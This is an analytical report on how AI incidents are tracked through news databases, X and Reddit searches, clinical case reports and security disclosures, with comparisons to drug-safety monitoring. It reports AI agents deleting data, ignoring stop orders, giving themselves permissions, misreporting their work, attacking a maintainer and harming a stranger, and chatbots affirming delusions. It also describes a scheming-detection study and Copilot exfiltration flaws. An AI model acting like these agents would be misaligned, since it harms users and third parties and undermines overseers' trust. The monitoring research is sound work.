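The OECD says on AIM that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news overall is growing faster. With about 1,000 AI events and 30 incidents or hazards a day, the share is 3%. If AI events doubled to 2,000 a day while incidents and hazards rose by half, to 45, the share would fall to 2.25%. The OECD (2026) described the share as stable in a conference talk in January 2026, so the fall may be recent or small.

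The share of AI news that covers incidents can fall without AI getting safer, because the total also includes product launches, company results and every other kind of AI news. A busy month on the stock market can lower the share even if the number of injuries stays the same.

According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AIM's rising monthly count mixes three trends: media attention, the spread of AI systems, and the rate of harm per use. Only a rise in the last would show that AI had become more dangerous. To isolate it, an analyst would need to know how much people use the systems, which is the kind of information NHTSA demanded from Waymo.

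Media attention can also distort the count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, makes this point about the AIID, which also relies on the news. More incidents get reported when the public is more interested in AI, but as AI becomes routine, a single failure may no longer seem worth a story. According to the proposal, underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention by a wide margin, though the proposal doesn't measure either. If so, the number of incidents could be growing even when the count stays flat.

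*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, February 2026) sorted media reports from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and compared their shares of coverage over time. Some themes' shares grew, some rose and then fell, and others declined. A theme's share could decline even if the press published more stories about it. The shares also don't measure how often the harm occurred, and the OECD warns in its methodology that the incidents AIM finds are probably only a subset of those worldwide.

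AIM worked differently before November 2024, which also complicates comparisons over long periods. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes an older system that examined sentences one at a time and estimated whether each described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. Its looser definition of an incident could include an unexpected event that caused no harm. Until the OECD reclassifies all the older records, a change in the data around that date may come from the new method.

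Reporters' interests have shifted several times. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped the articles in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, while stories about predictive policing and biased algorithms became more common. Generative AI became the main topic in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, but the paper attributes this to a gap in the database's data collection, so the drop may not mean that fewer incidents occurred.

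### RiskNet: a larger search in two languages

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched a much larger news archive of about 683 million items. The team, based mainly at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, used a list of more than 100 AI terms to narrow these to about 2.4 million items on AI. They added 2.98 million negative articles about AI from a commercial collection, then used a language model to pick out 777,100 reports of AI risks.

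The researchers then separated reports of specific events from general discussion. A report counted as describing an event only if it identified a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. About a third of the reports (264,776) met these criteria. Most of the warnings and forecasts that AIM lists as hazards would probably not meet them.

| Source | Language | Years | Starting size | Reports of specific events |
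|---|---|---|---|---|
| China News, a licensed commercial collection | Chinese | 2023–2025 | 2.98 million negative articles about AI | 177,000 |
| CommonCrawl News, an open web archive | English | 2022–2025 | 674 million articles | 80,200 |
| AIID and AIAAIC | Mixed | 2016–2025 | about 9,500 reports | 6,100 |
| OpenNewsArchive | Chinese | 2023 | 8.8 million articles | 1,400 |

The team also searched trending topics on Chinese platforms and some news websites. It found about 1,600 reports of AI risks but used none of them as reports of specific events.

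Two thirds of the event reports in RiskNet come from the only collection that Zhang and colleagues bought. That collection starts in October 2023, so a jump in Chinese incidents around then would reflect the purchase. RiskNet is also nearly all in English and Chinese, so a Portuguese case would probably appear only if an English-language outlet covered it. Zhang and colleagues advise against treating the counts as exhaustive and recommend publishing the mix of sources alongside any comparison between countries.

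In RiskNet, software grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents, almost three times as many as AIM has. RiskNet has far more Chinese news than AIM, and its grouping tends to split one event into several, so the gap doesn't prove that AIM missed that many incidents.

Incidents have 4.87 reports on average and as many as 151, but 16,197 of them (29.8%) have only one. Some of these will be fragments of bigger stories that the software failed to match. Still, many incidents probably did appear in just one article, and a company that reads only the major papers would miss most of those.

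RiskNet is more useful for research than for spotting new incidents. Its current data end in 2025, and outsiders must apply for access to the full collection, which the team grants for academic work. AIM is free and updates daily, though it may take up to four days to process an event. A developer that relied on AIM alone could therefore first learn of a power cut that AI had helped cause more than two days after it happened. The Code's two-day reporting period would start only then, so the developer wouldn't be in breach for learning late, but the AI Office would get the news late too.

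### What makes the news

News editors choose stories that people will want to read. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for cases of AI systems pursuing hidden aims, this favours incidents that are new, emotional or centred on a person, or that cause measurable harm, such as a death. Technical incidents in which nobody dies are much less likely to be reported. Many of the cases the paper looks for are of this kind, so it proposes a different method.

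Some of the AI Act's categories of serious incident are more likely to get news coverage than others. A death after conversations with a chatbot gives reporters a victim, a grieving family and a date. A hiring tool with a slight bias may infringe fundamental rights on a large scale, but there is no single event to report, so reporters usually need a researcher, a lawsuit or a whistleblower to show them the pattern.

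News reports can also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from AIM, the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. The researchers think that dependency on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems are probably undercounted, because they rarely produce a single event that someone can report. Every record came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so none contained a child's own account.

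*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The paper compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies disclose to American investors, and linked OpenAI to more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet. OpenAI also has a very large number of users, so the count alone can't show how much is due to press attention and how much to use.

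Language can affect which crimes a database records as well as how many. According to a roundup of new cases by the AI Incident Database (2026), deepfake scams often follow the same template across borders but impersonate a person or institution that local people trust. An English-speaking editor might not recognise that person. AIM has records from Bulgaria, Vietnam and many other countries, but in September 2026 the OECD let users filter them by only four languages: Arabic, English, French and German.

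Checking several databases doesn't remove these biases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the three databases, 7,027 of them from AIM. Every entry was based on a news article. If an event appears in all three databases, the entries may come from the same story and would then be only one piece of evidence.

Relying on news reports is a particular risk for smaller developers because the reports may not name them. If a chatbot in a pharmacy's app gives dangerous advice, the story will probably name the pharmacy and perhaps the app, but often not the company that trained the model. A developer that searches only for its own name would miss the story, so it should also search for its customers' products, which requires an up-to-date list of them.

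### What reporters add

A good reporter phones the victim, asks the company for its side, obtains documents and looks for other witnesses, which no classifier in AIM can do. This makes a carefully reported story better evidence than an unchecked complaint, even though reporters can't seize a phone as the police can. Media reports were enough to prompt NHTSA's investigation of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

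News stories also tend to name people and products. In November 2026 AIM recorded that Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. Baude later recovered the files, so the incident was far from serious. But the record identifies the user, the product and the task, which Anthropic could use to start searching its own records. Most entries in Charlotin's list of invented citations don't even include the model's name.

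News outlets vary in how much they check their stories, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify the ones AIM collects. Forty articles may all repeat one agency report, which may in turn repeat a police statement, so a developer needs to trace a claim to its original source before treating wide coverage as confirmation. Some stories also leave out the most useful detail for good reasons. On 6 December AIM listed a case from Gragnano, Italy, where pupils had used an AI app to make explicit images of their classmates. A newspaper would normally withhold the children's names in such a case, and without a name or an account the app's maker would have little to search for.

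Reporters usually ask a company for comment before they publish, so its press office may hear of an incident before AIM or the safety team does. If the reporter's questions give reasonable grounds to suspect that the model was involved, the Code's deadline may start when the press office receives them. A press officer who drafts a reply without passing the questions on could use up most of a two-day deadline.

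## Posts on social media

News editors tend to pass over technical failures that injure nobody, but the people affected may post about them the same day. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote on X that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on code changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X within days and promised new safeguards. According to *Scheming in the wild*, the attention forced an update to the agent.

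Lemkin's posts on X also repeated the agent's incorrect claim that it could not restore the data. The restore worked when he tried it. An honest post can be wrong about the damage if the person relied on the AI's own account. The posts also blamed Replit, not the companies whose models its agent ran on.

### A search of 3.4 million posts

Few posts about AI failures get as much attention as Lemkin's. In *Scheming in the wild*, published in April 2026, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, tested whether software could find those that get less. They looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the AI's user or developer wants. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly going against its user's wishes, so their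 total is not a count of AI systems with secret plans.

The team collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The team used more than 1,000 keywords, ranging from "sandbagging" to "yikes".

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
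| Posts that a cheap language model kept after a first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Distinct incidents after grouping posts about the same event | 698 |

The researchers told the first model to keep any borderline post. The stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the text in each image and rated how strong and credible the evidence was. They told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that scheming, or something like it, explained better than an ordinary error did. The evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post somewhat doubtful.

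No incident scored 9 and only one scored 8. Another 29 scored 7, and 152 scored 6. The remaining 516, almost three quarters of the total, scored 5.

The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package. A volunteer maintainer rejected the change, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. The volunteer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not call for such an attack. Few of the other incidents have as much evidence. In many of them, an agent deleted files, ignored an order to stop, gave itself permissions or reported work it had not done.

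Most of the harm was small or easy to repair, which the researchers attributed to agents working mainly with code and data. In one of the exceptions, an agent destroyed a system holding two and a half years of students' work. The most serious case, an alleged link between a chatbot and a murder-suicide, came from a lawsuit that Reuters had reported, so a developer that followed the news would have heard of it without searching X. But the AIID held only a small fraction of the 698 incidents, and anyone who relied on it would have missed most of the minor ones.

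### What the check on 52 posts measured

The researchers tested nine models on 52 posts to choose one for scoring. Two experts scored each post, discussed any scores more than two points apart, and the team took the average as the consensus. Each model then scored every post three times. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a two-point gap between scores four times as heavily as a one-point gap.

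The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. The higher figure doesn't prove that the model was the better judge, because an average of two people's scores is usually less erratic than either person's and so is easier to agree with. The team also picked the model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts used to calculate the 0.77, and a model chosen that way tends to do a little worse on new material.

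The team had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with no sign of scheming. The check therefore doesn't measure precision, the share of the 895 high-scoring posts that were real cases. With so few real cases among so many posts, even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Having people judge a random sample of the 895 would give a direct estimate of precision.

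In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on their own search of Reddit. Two researchers judged 50 randomly chosen posts that a language model had labelled as about AI harm. The precision was 0.70, so 15 of the 50 posts were mislabelled. Their filter's task was easier than CLTR's, which would tend to raise precision, but they had also told it to keep doubtful posts, which would tend to lower it. Its precision therefore can't be substituted for CLTR's missing figure.

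The missing figure matters because so many incidents scored 5. If Claude had scored every post one point too high, only 182 of the 698 incidents would remain. The two experts could differ by two points without having to discuss it.

People could read all 895 posts. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) had a second person check each of the 487 records of events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those involved actual harm.

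### One post per incident

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one incident, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Seven other popular stories accounted for another 43. That leaves 740 posts for the other 690 incidents, so the search found only one post for at least 640 of the 698 incidents.

Software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. Finally, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts and split some that the software had merged wrongly.

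Replit's entries suggest that the review also split groups of posts it should have kept together. The team counted one group of five posts as five incidents. Two of the posts, from October and December, were about the deletion of a production database, apparently the one Lemkin had reported in July, before the study period began. Two more were an original report and a follow-up about a single wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of failures by several agents. By a stricter count, the group contains one new incident. The researchers acknowledge that their method can both miss duplicates and merge separate events. A few such errors would barely change the total of 698, but they could make Replit appear to have had several new failures months after it changed its product.

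### Why the count rose

The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore can't explain the whole rise.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and estimated growth of about 47% a month. When they allowed for the growing number of screened and negative posts, the estimate fell to roughly 27% a month but remained statistically significant. The growth is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but this analysis doesn't show what caused it.

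As with AIM's count, that would take figures on use, such as how many tasks people gave to AI agents. Suppose agents misbehave in one task in a million and users post about every case. If people ran 65 million tasks in the first month and 319 million in the last, the count would rise from 65 to 319 even though agents were just as reliable. CLTR had no such figures, and agents were spreading. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Users may also have become more willing to post screenshots after seeing other people's get attention.

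The CLTR researchers accept most of this. They list four possible causes of the trend: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in how people report and changes in the models' tendencies. They also note that companies released several popular agent products during the study. The researchers think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than their count, and they want internal data from developers to establish how often such behaviour occurs. Undercounting wouldn't by itself distort the trend, but a change in the share of cases that people post would.

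CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory reported 306 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's 158, according to the Chinese portal Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) puts the July figure at more than 300.

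July's 306 incidents averaged about 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day over the study's last 32 days. If the observatory's method stayed the same, the count returned in July to about its February and March level after a quiet June, which is hard to reconcile with steady growth of 47% a month. The counts also don't show that agents improved in the spring, because every month's count depends on how much people use agents and how often they post, and both are unknown.

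Most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, and most cases did no significant harm, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The observatory classed a growing share as more severe because of how much deception or misalignment they involved. In one case, an agent harmed a stranger by removing them from the waiting list for a popular gym class in Australia so that its user could have the place. The user had not asked it to do this.

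AIM, another database, drew on news coverage of the observatory to create a single entry for more than 300 separate incidents, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July, fewer than the observatory counted in July alone.

### Fake screenshots and honest mistakes

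The CLTR study accepted two main kinds of evidence, shared chats and screenshots. A shared chat is a page on the AI company's website that anyone with the link can read. The researchers say users can't fake these pages, which makes them good evidence of what the AI wrote. A reader may not see instructions that the user stored elsewhere, so the pages may be weaker evidence of why the AI wrote it. The user can also take the page down.

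A screenshot is much easier to fake than a shared chat. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser and then take a picture of it. But a search limited to shared chats would miss most of what agents do, because many agents run in a programmer's command line or inside another company's app, where there may be no chat to share.

*Scheming in the wild* filters out fakes mainly through its instructions to the scoring model, Claude, which had to reject jokes, scams and advertising and consider whether the evidence was plausible. That should remove crude fakes, but Claude saw only the post, so a careful forgery could pass. The researchers acknowledge that some inauthentic reports may remain. They suggest contacting the poster if more certainty is needed, and giving priority to shared chats in future. The developer may also be able to look for the conversation in its own records.

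Even a genuine screenshot may not show why an agent did something harmful. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, it may have ignored the user's instruction or misunderstood it, and the screenshot would look the same. The researchers told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but they describe the boundary between ignoring and misunderstanding an instruction as blurred, and they say that poor understanding could explain the more severe harms they found. Some posts relied on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This text may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, so a sentence about hiding something from the user is weaker evidence than an action the model actually hid.

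For a company tracking serious incidents, the agent's intent is often secondary. The EU definition depends on the harm, and if a clinic loses its patients' records, the harm is the same whether the agent misread an instruction or ignored it. Intent matters more under California's SB 53, which covers models that deceive their developers, but a user's screenshot would rarely show such deception.

### What Reddit users notice

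Many X users work in technology, which helps explain why coding agents dominate CLTR's collection. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which searched Reddit, has a similar slant. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, used 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight forums about AI tools and agents. Forums on other uses, such as writing or office work, had fewer than 100 members and little activity.

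Mittal and colleagues' classifier found 4,367 posts about an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They tuned it to avoid false alarms. On 95 posts that people had also labelled, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures in that sample. They used the posts to list 23 ways in which agents fail, and did not try to measure how often agents fail.

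The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of AI agents. The participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. People who had never experienced a particular failure considered it harder to notice than people who had. The participants' unprompted memories and the Reddit posts were both poor evidence of how common the failures were.

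People don't post about failures they haven't noticed, which seriously limits posts as a source. A user is likely to complain about an agent that runs for hours without getting anywhere, because it is annoying and costs money, but may see no sign that an agent has leaked a customer's details. Exposure of sensitive information was the failure that the fewest participants had encountered, which could mean that it is rare or that people overlook it.

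Rowe and colleagues searched more widely, through 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums. They kept about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. Not all of these describe incidents, since a post about dread of losing one's job to AI could qualify. But the collection includes harms that would hardly appear in a developer's logs, such as grief after a company discontinues an AI companion, which begins when the conversations stop.

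### What drug safety learned from posts

Drug regulators faced a similar problem years earlier. They learn about side effects largely through voluntary reports from doctors and patients, but few people report them, and the data can take a long time to become available, as *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* explains. Patients were already discussing their medicines online, so regulators and drug companies wanted to know whether those posts could reveal side effects sooner.

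WEB-RADR, a European project of regulators, companies and universities, tested this directly. Caster and colleagues published the main results in 2018. They collected millions of Twitter (now X) and Facebook posts about 75 drugs, written between March 2012 and March 2015. For comparison, they used reports from the same period in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports. They checked both sources against side effects experts had already confirmed, including a set of 200 that the project had compiled.

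The researchers applied the same statistical methods to both sources. These methods raise an alert when a drug and a symptom appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The researchers measured how often the methods ranked real side effects above false ones. Random guessing would score 0.5. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53, and VigiBase scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on the project's own set. The posts produced an alert for at most 31 of the 200 side effects (16%) before each became a recognised signal, compared with 66 (33%) for VigiBase.

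WEB-RADR therefore advised against using posts for broad searches at the expense of other drug-safety work, though it saw some promise in neglected areas, such as the use of drugs during pregnancy. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, reports this advice but criticises the method behind it. WEB-RADR recognised side effects mainly by matching strings of text, which the reviewers call extremely basic even for its time.

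There is little evidence on detection speed beyond WEB-RADR. An earlier review, *Utility of social media and crowd-intelligence data for pharmacovigilance*, found 19 documents with information on how useful posts were, only one of which examined the timing of detection.

People also seem less likely to post about the worst side effects. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared patients' reviews on AskaPatient with reports to the FDA. For muscle pain with atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, 2.5% of the posts described a serious event, compared with 38.2% of the official reports. The people posting were also about ten years younger on average. If AI users behave the same way, a developer that searches posts will find many complaints but few of the cases the AI Act requires it to report.

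Some of WEB-RADR's difficulties matter less when searching for AI incidents. Language models are much better than string matching at telling whether someone is describing a side effect, a fear or a joke. A single post about muscle pain after taking a drug proves little, because muscle pain has many causes, so researchers need statistics to connect it with the drug. A screenshot of an agent deleting files can show directly that the agent did it. But posts about someone falling ill after taking a chatbot's advice have the same problem as posts about drugs, because the illness may have another cause.

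The comparison with VigiBase is harder to apply to AI. Drug regulators already had a large collection of official reports, so posts had to add something to it. AI has no such collection, so a source that performs worse than VigiBase could still be the best one available. There is also no agreed list of confirmed AI incidents to test a search against. CLTR could build a small one from incidents that courts or regulators later confirmed, and check how many its software would have found on X before news outlets reported them.

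The CLTR researchers draw an analogy with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients can report reactions to medicines. They say the scheme is valuable even though nobody can guarantee that every report is reliable. But a Yellow Card goes to a regulator, on a form that collects the details the regulator needs. It is therefore more like the reports in VigiBase, which did better than social media posts in WEB-RADR's test. The analogy supports giving AI users somewhere to report incidents more than it supports searching their posts.

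### Privacy and access to posts

CLTR removed usernames and account numbers before anyone examined the posts, and used only language models that don't keep the text for training. The researchers believe that people who post a screenshot to warn others have agreed to public scrutiny. But the paper lists the ID numbers of individual posts and links to them, so a reader can reach the account in one click. Rowe and colleagues instead published only summaries and paraphrased their examples so that nobody could find the originals through a search engine.

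Readers can check CLTR's examples for themselves, but the people who posted them lose some privacy. Although Rowe and colleagues protect posters better, nobody can trace a conversation from their published dataset. A developer investigating a possible death would need the original post, and probably the name of the person who wrote it.

European law may make such searches harder. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes draft guidelines on web scraping from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities. The board expects companies that scrape the web for AI training data to filter out sensitive data, such as health information, both before and after collection. The draft concerns training rather than incident searches, but the underlying rules on sensitive data apply to both. A filter that removed health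 information would also remove posts about people whom a chatbot had made ill. EU law makes an exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public about themselves, but this doesn't cover a post about a sick relative.

The platforms also control what anyone can search. CLTR collected its posts through X's official data interface, while Mittal and colleagues used an archive of old Reddit posts. Rowe and colleagues used an existing crawl of Reddit that captured only some of the comments, so they left comments out. They may have missed useful evidence, since other users might ask in the comments which model was involved or say that the same thing had happened to them.

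The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to their public data to study risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. An AI company's safety team would not qualify, because the researchers must be independent of commercial interests. It would have to pay for the data, accept the platform's terms, or rely on outside researchers to publish what they find.

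## Research papers and security disclosures

Researchers can often obtain evidence that a post leaves out, such as a patient's blood test or a complete conversation. Their papers may describe a real case of harm, a pattern across many users, or a weakness found only in testing. The AIID normally counts only the real case as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or near harm. It classes studies of many users that don't identify individual events as "issues", along with papers on theoretical attacks. It normally excludes demonstrations of attacks that have harmed nobody.

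These rules make sense for a database that counts events, but a developer needs the other papers too. A developer that learns of a weakness in time may prevent it from harming anyone, and a study of many users may show that a single complaint was one of dozens.

### A poisoning without the chat log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been using sodium bromide instead of table salt. He told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning.

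The doctors could confirm the bromide poisoning. The patient's blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, and the top of the reference range is 7.3. He had hallucinations, spent three weeks in hospital and recovered. But the doctors did not have the conversation, so they had only his account of ChatGPT's part in the poisoning. They inferred from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0.

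They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account more plausible, but it doesn't establish what ChatGPT told him, since its answers vary and depend on earlier messages. The AIID, which records allegations as well as proven facts, lists the case as an incident with "Reportedly" in the title. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

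### Psychosis cases with a transcript

In two recent reports of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions or hallucinations, doctors did have the patient's conversation with the chatbot. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She gave GPT-4o more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

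Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot had helped her delusions form. But she had also gone without sleep, was taking a prescription stimulant and had a mood disorder. Three months later, after another period of little sleep, she relapsed. By then ChatGPT had moved her to GPT-5, and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The doctors acknowledge that this is evidence that chatbots play a more coincidental role.

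*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in London who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He gave Shah and Morrin a transcript of his exchanges with GPT-4o, which continued until he was in the emergency department. GPT-4o advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. It also affirmed his grandiose beliefs, played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug at first, and told staff that a chatbot's advice had influenced him.

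Shah and Morrin could not determine whether ChatGPT had contributed to the patient's illness, and thought the drugs were the more likely cause. The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is stronger, because its advice is in the transcript and he cited that advice when he refused treatment. He accepted olanzapine once admitted, so the refusal may have done little harm. Even this transcript may not explain the chatbot's tone, since he could have asked it in a separate chat to be highly supportive.

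Other reports give a developer less information. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a man whose delusions centred on his work with AI. Tests supported his father's account of cannabis and steroid use, but the doctors knew about the AI only from him and his father. The report doesn't name the product. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, including some that falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder. This report doesn't name the chatbot either, so every developer that reads it could assume the chatbot was another developer's.

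### Patterns in hospital records and chat logs

A developer can't tell from a handful of case reports how many patients are affected. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes.

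They found 73 patients. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as finding recipes. Of the first 28, 17 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these 28 patients and triggered new ones in three.

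The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the search, which is probably an undercount because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or a clinician asks. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT, so neither figure confirms the other.

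Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove GPT-4o was to blame. More people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians may have become more likely to ask about them. The notes named ChatGPT in 15 cases, and the researchers had no chat logs to identify the model.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied far fewer people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, but they could read what the chatbots wrote. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked all 81 that it had flagged for suicidal thoughts, confirming 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only slightly more than half of these cases.

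Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusions, so their study can't show how common such conversations are. They couldn't determine which model was involved for nine of the 19 users. Their summaries describe one user who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A developer would need to investigate that death as a possible serious incident, even though it appears in a study of patterns.

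### From a security flaw to a fix

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish the details once the company has had time to fix it. In December 2025 the security firm Varonis reported a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a government security alert, an attacker could have used a malicious link to take information from services the victim had connected to Copilot. Microsoft released fixes on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report.

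Microsoft said users did not have to do anything. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and reports that Varonis found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft could check for abuse more thoroughly, because outside firms wouldn't normally have access to its logs.

Two earlier Copilot flaws took about five months each to fix. Aim Security, another security firm, warned Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025. The Decoder reports that Microsoft issued a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and Aim published only after Microsoft had dealt with them. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), dates from 11 June and lists exploitation as "none". Varonis reported the other flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according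 to The Next Web.

None of the three would normally count as an incident in the AIID, because nobody is known to have suffered harm. Microsoft also learned little from their publication that it hadn't already learned privately. Publication was more useful to other developers, because Varonis warned that its technique might work on their systems too. With earlier publication, those developers could have tested for the problem months sooner, but attackers could also have started looking for it sooner.

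Some companies are now shortening the wait. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software. Starting in January 2027, it cuts the usual period before publication from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic reasons that if one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. The company will allow longer for flaws that are hard to fix. Microsoft would have missed both deadlines with all three Copilot flaws.

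Developers can't yet rely on a single public list of weaknesses. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in the public AI Vulnerability Database, compared with the 1,366 incidents they give for the AIID. Developers therefore also have to follow research papers and security firms' announcements, and give researchers reasons to contact them directly, such as legal protection and rewards.

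### How drug companies screen the literature

Drug companies must follow stricter rules for reading research. The European Medicines Agency sets them out in Module VI of its guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices. A company authorised to sell a drug in the EU must search widely used medical databases, such as Medline or Embase, at least once a week. It must also monitor local journals in the countries where it has authorisation.

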